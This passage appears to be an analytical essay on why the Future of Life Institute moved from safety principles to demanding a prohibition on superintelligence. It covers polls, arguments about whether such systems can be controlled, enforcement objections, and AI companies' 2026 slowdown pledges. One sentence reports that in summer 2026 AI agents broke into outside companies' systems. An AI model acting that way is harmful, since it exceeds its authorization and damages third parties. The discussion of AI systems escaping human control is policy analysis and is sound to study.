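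FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists early signers including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. It names no head of a leading AI company.

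The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The statement's site has shown a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō. FLI's list of open letters shows 106,385. The site's total is probably an earlier count.

FLI also published a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The pollsters first explained terms such as "superhuman AI" and asked about benefits as well as risks. According to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

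The 64% therefore combines people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions with people who would never accept it. Tegmark says in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes the 31% who chose neither position, some of whom may have had no opinion. Very few respondents thought that developers would never build superhuman AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025).

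### Why the demands hardened

Faster progress in AI best fits the timing of the change in FLI's demands. In 2017 the Asilomar signers could say only that there was no consensus on the limits of future AI. FLI dated its pause letter eight days after GPT-4's release. By March 2025 Aguirre was citing forecasts of a 25% chance that AGI would arrive within one to two years. But the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, came too late to explain the statement on superintelligence.

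Advances in AI explain FLI's urgency better than they explain its decision to call for a prohibition, since Anthropic's leaders saw the same advances and concluded that a careful company should stay at the frontier of AI development.

Company lobbying may explain part of that choice. FLI failed to get compulsory outside assessment into the EU's AI Act in 2023, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Less than six months later, Aguirre complained in his essay that companies say they favor reasonable regulation but "nearly always seem to oppose any particular regulation", with SB 1047 as his example. Advocates have less reason to ask for moderate rules if they expect them all to fail. However, FLI had already called for a government moratorium in March 2023, before either defeat.

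Buterin's gift made it safer for FLI to offend other funders and the industry, but it did not by itself lead FLI to demand a ban. He made the gift in 2021, almost two years before the pause letter and more than four years before the statement. In the meantime, FLI lobbied for fairly conventional product rules in Brussels and paid people to imagine a happy future with AGI.

FLI's loss of industry allies looks more like a result of its stronger demands than a cause of them, at least at first. Hassabis and Sutskever signed FLI's principles in 2017, when it was not asking anyone to stop. In 2023 most company leaders did not sign the pause letter, but two months later they signed a milder statement from the Center for AI Safety. After that FLI had fewer industry allies to lose, which may have made its next demand easier to make.

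Public opinion was favorable from early on. In April 2023, three weeks after the letter, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about a pause. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* found "clear evidence" of support for slowing AI. FLI's own poll probably did not shape the statement, since its website dates the text to 22 September 2025, a week before the polling began.

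Polls may have had more influence on how FLI presents its case. The preamble to the 2026 declaration, quoted in Joebot's *TIME Keeps on Slipping into the Future*, warns of "a race to replace" people in most jobs and as caregivers and companions. These worries rank high with the public.

Public support for slowing AI did not make it a high priority for voters, however. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites a poll from autumn 2026 in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after rising as much in one week as in the whole previous year. An organization guided only by polls would have had little reason to make superintelligence its main subject in 2025.

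FLI's leaders most likely turned to demanding prohibition because rapid AI progress convinced them that little time was left, and defeats over milder rules convinced them that those rules would not come soon enough. It is unclear how much each factor contributed, because FLI does not publish its board's discussions.

### The case for prohibition

FLI's case depends on the claim that nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people. AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next. In the FLI essay, Aguirre compares this plan to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will not do what the fern wants.

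The comparison shows how a goal can get lost as it passes through many intermediaries. It does not show that this must happen, because engineers, unlike the fern, can test each new model. Aguirre accepts that the formal results on uncontrollability fall short of mathematical proof.

He also argues that people would give up surprisingly little, because narrow systems can already do valuable science. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. If superintelligence has benefits that such tools cannot provide, people can still have them after scientists learn to build it safely, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent.

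The argument is strong if the risk is substantial and the delay is short. It weakens as the delay grows, because people who are ill now may not live to see a later cure. Aguirre calls this "a real cost" but still thinks the danger outweighs it.

Some critics reject the premise that AI could turn on its creators. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, compares the idea to a science fiction film and suspects that the industry's warnings serve its financial interests. That suspicion is harder to apply to FLI, which refuses AI companies' money and wants to forbid their most ambitious product, though FLI's sincerity is not evidence that its warnings are right.

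### Objections to a ban

A law against superintelligence has to define it, and FLI has used two definitions. The statement's preamble refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the announcement requires only that they outperform everyone at "most" cognitive tasks. A ban using the announcement's definition would cover an AI that beat every human at three-quarters of cognitive tasks, but a ban using the preamble's definition would not.

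The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that the idea of superintelligence makes sense. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and none can learn about the world without observing it. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that such progress will at some point pass human ability. That is a reasonable answer to Pinker, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a particular training run is illegal.

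Aguirre proposes regulating computation instead. A regulator can count operations before a system is built, but can test its intelligence only afterward, when the company would be under great pressure to use it. Like the EU's threshold, his cap can miss a small but capable model.

Verification is also difficult. One hidden data center could defeat a worldwide ban, and governments have military reasons to cheat. Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce and hard to make. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because unlike uranium they can report their location. But better software also makes them several times more useful each year. Aguirre accepts that an agreement could work only if China and the United States had each first decided, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

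American opponents of a ban fear that China would keep developing AI if the US stopped. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* answers that a US slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they often copy American models through distillation. This may hold for a few years of slower progress, but the argument is weaker for a long ban, which would give Chinese companies time and a strong incentive to do their own frontier research.

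The scientific consensus condition raises a different problem, because the statement does not say who would decide whether consensus exists. A determined minority of researchers could dispute the evidence for decades. In the announcement, Bengio says scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard that hardly any useful technology would meet. The statement requires only "broad" consensus, however, not unanimity. FLI's allies would also say that an experimental technology with a real chance of killing everyone should wait as long as necessary. On that view, a ban that never ended would be evidence that the danger was real, though it might equally be evidence that the exit conditions were badly written.

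Public support is also hard to measure. FLI does not say whether a poll, an election or a treaty would establish it, or whether Americans could decide for people in other countries.

Buterin's objection that enforcement could concentrate power applies to Aguirre's plan, because a government that can switch off chips can use that power to shut down the business of a rival or critic. Aguirre concedes that his plan looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation" within a country, and he would not exempt open models from the safety rules. He considers this safer than letting governments merge with AI companies and take over the most powerful systems.

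He also suggests protections, such as letting inspectors see how much computation a company used without seeing its data or models, and having several authorities share control of the licenses. If a license needed signatures from any three of five governments, no single government could grant or block it. This is the best reply anyone at FLI has given to Buterin's concern, but it works only if the governments do not collude. The statement and the declaration leave it out, so their supporters have endorsed a ban without endorsing any limit on the people who would enforce it.

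### The companies' calls to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to ask for slower development themselves. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.

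On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems, as if they were employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on shared safety standards; and governments would cooperate internationally on the risks. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no such commitment, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reported that Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward".

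These proposals are closer to FLI's 2017 and 2023 texts than to its current demand. Shared safety standards resemble the fifth Asilomar principle, which Hassabis had signed nine years earlier, and FLI asked for outside auditors in the pause letter. Amodei would let companies keep making their models more capable, and he wrote that progress would "still seem fast", whereas FLI now wants companies to stop before they reach superintelligence and let scientists and the public decide whether to resume.

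Amodei also opposes stopping, arguing that it would deprive people of the technology's benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares asks, if the companies are so worried, "why not just stop?" Amodei's concern about rivals is a fair reason for one company not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a ban covering every company and country, if governments could verify it.

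FLI does not seem to have published a direct reply to Amodei. It held an assembly in Washington three days after his essay, but had planned it beforehand. Its leaders' clearest response came in November, when Tegmark and Aguirre signed the MisAnthropic Statement. They evidently did not consider a promise to slow down a substitute for a law.

Aguirre complained in 2025 that companies support regulation only in general. That complaint fits the slowdown in the September proposals, which had no agreed speed, and no company said what it would do if a competitor refused to slow down. The complaint fits access for evaluators less well, because that is a specific commitment that outsiders can check.
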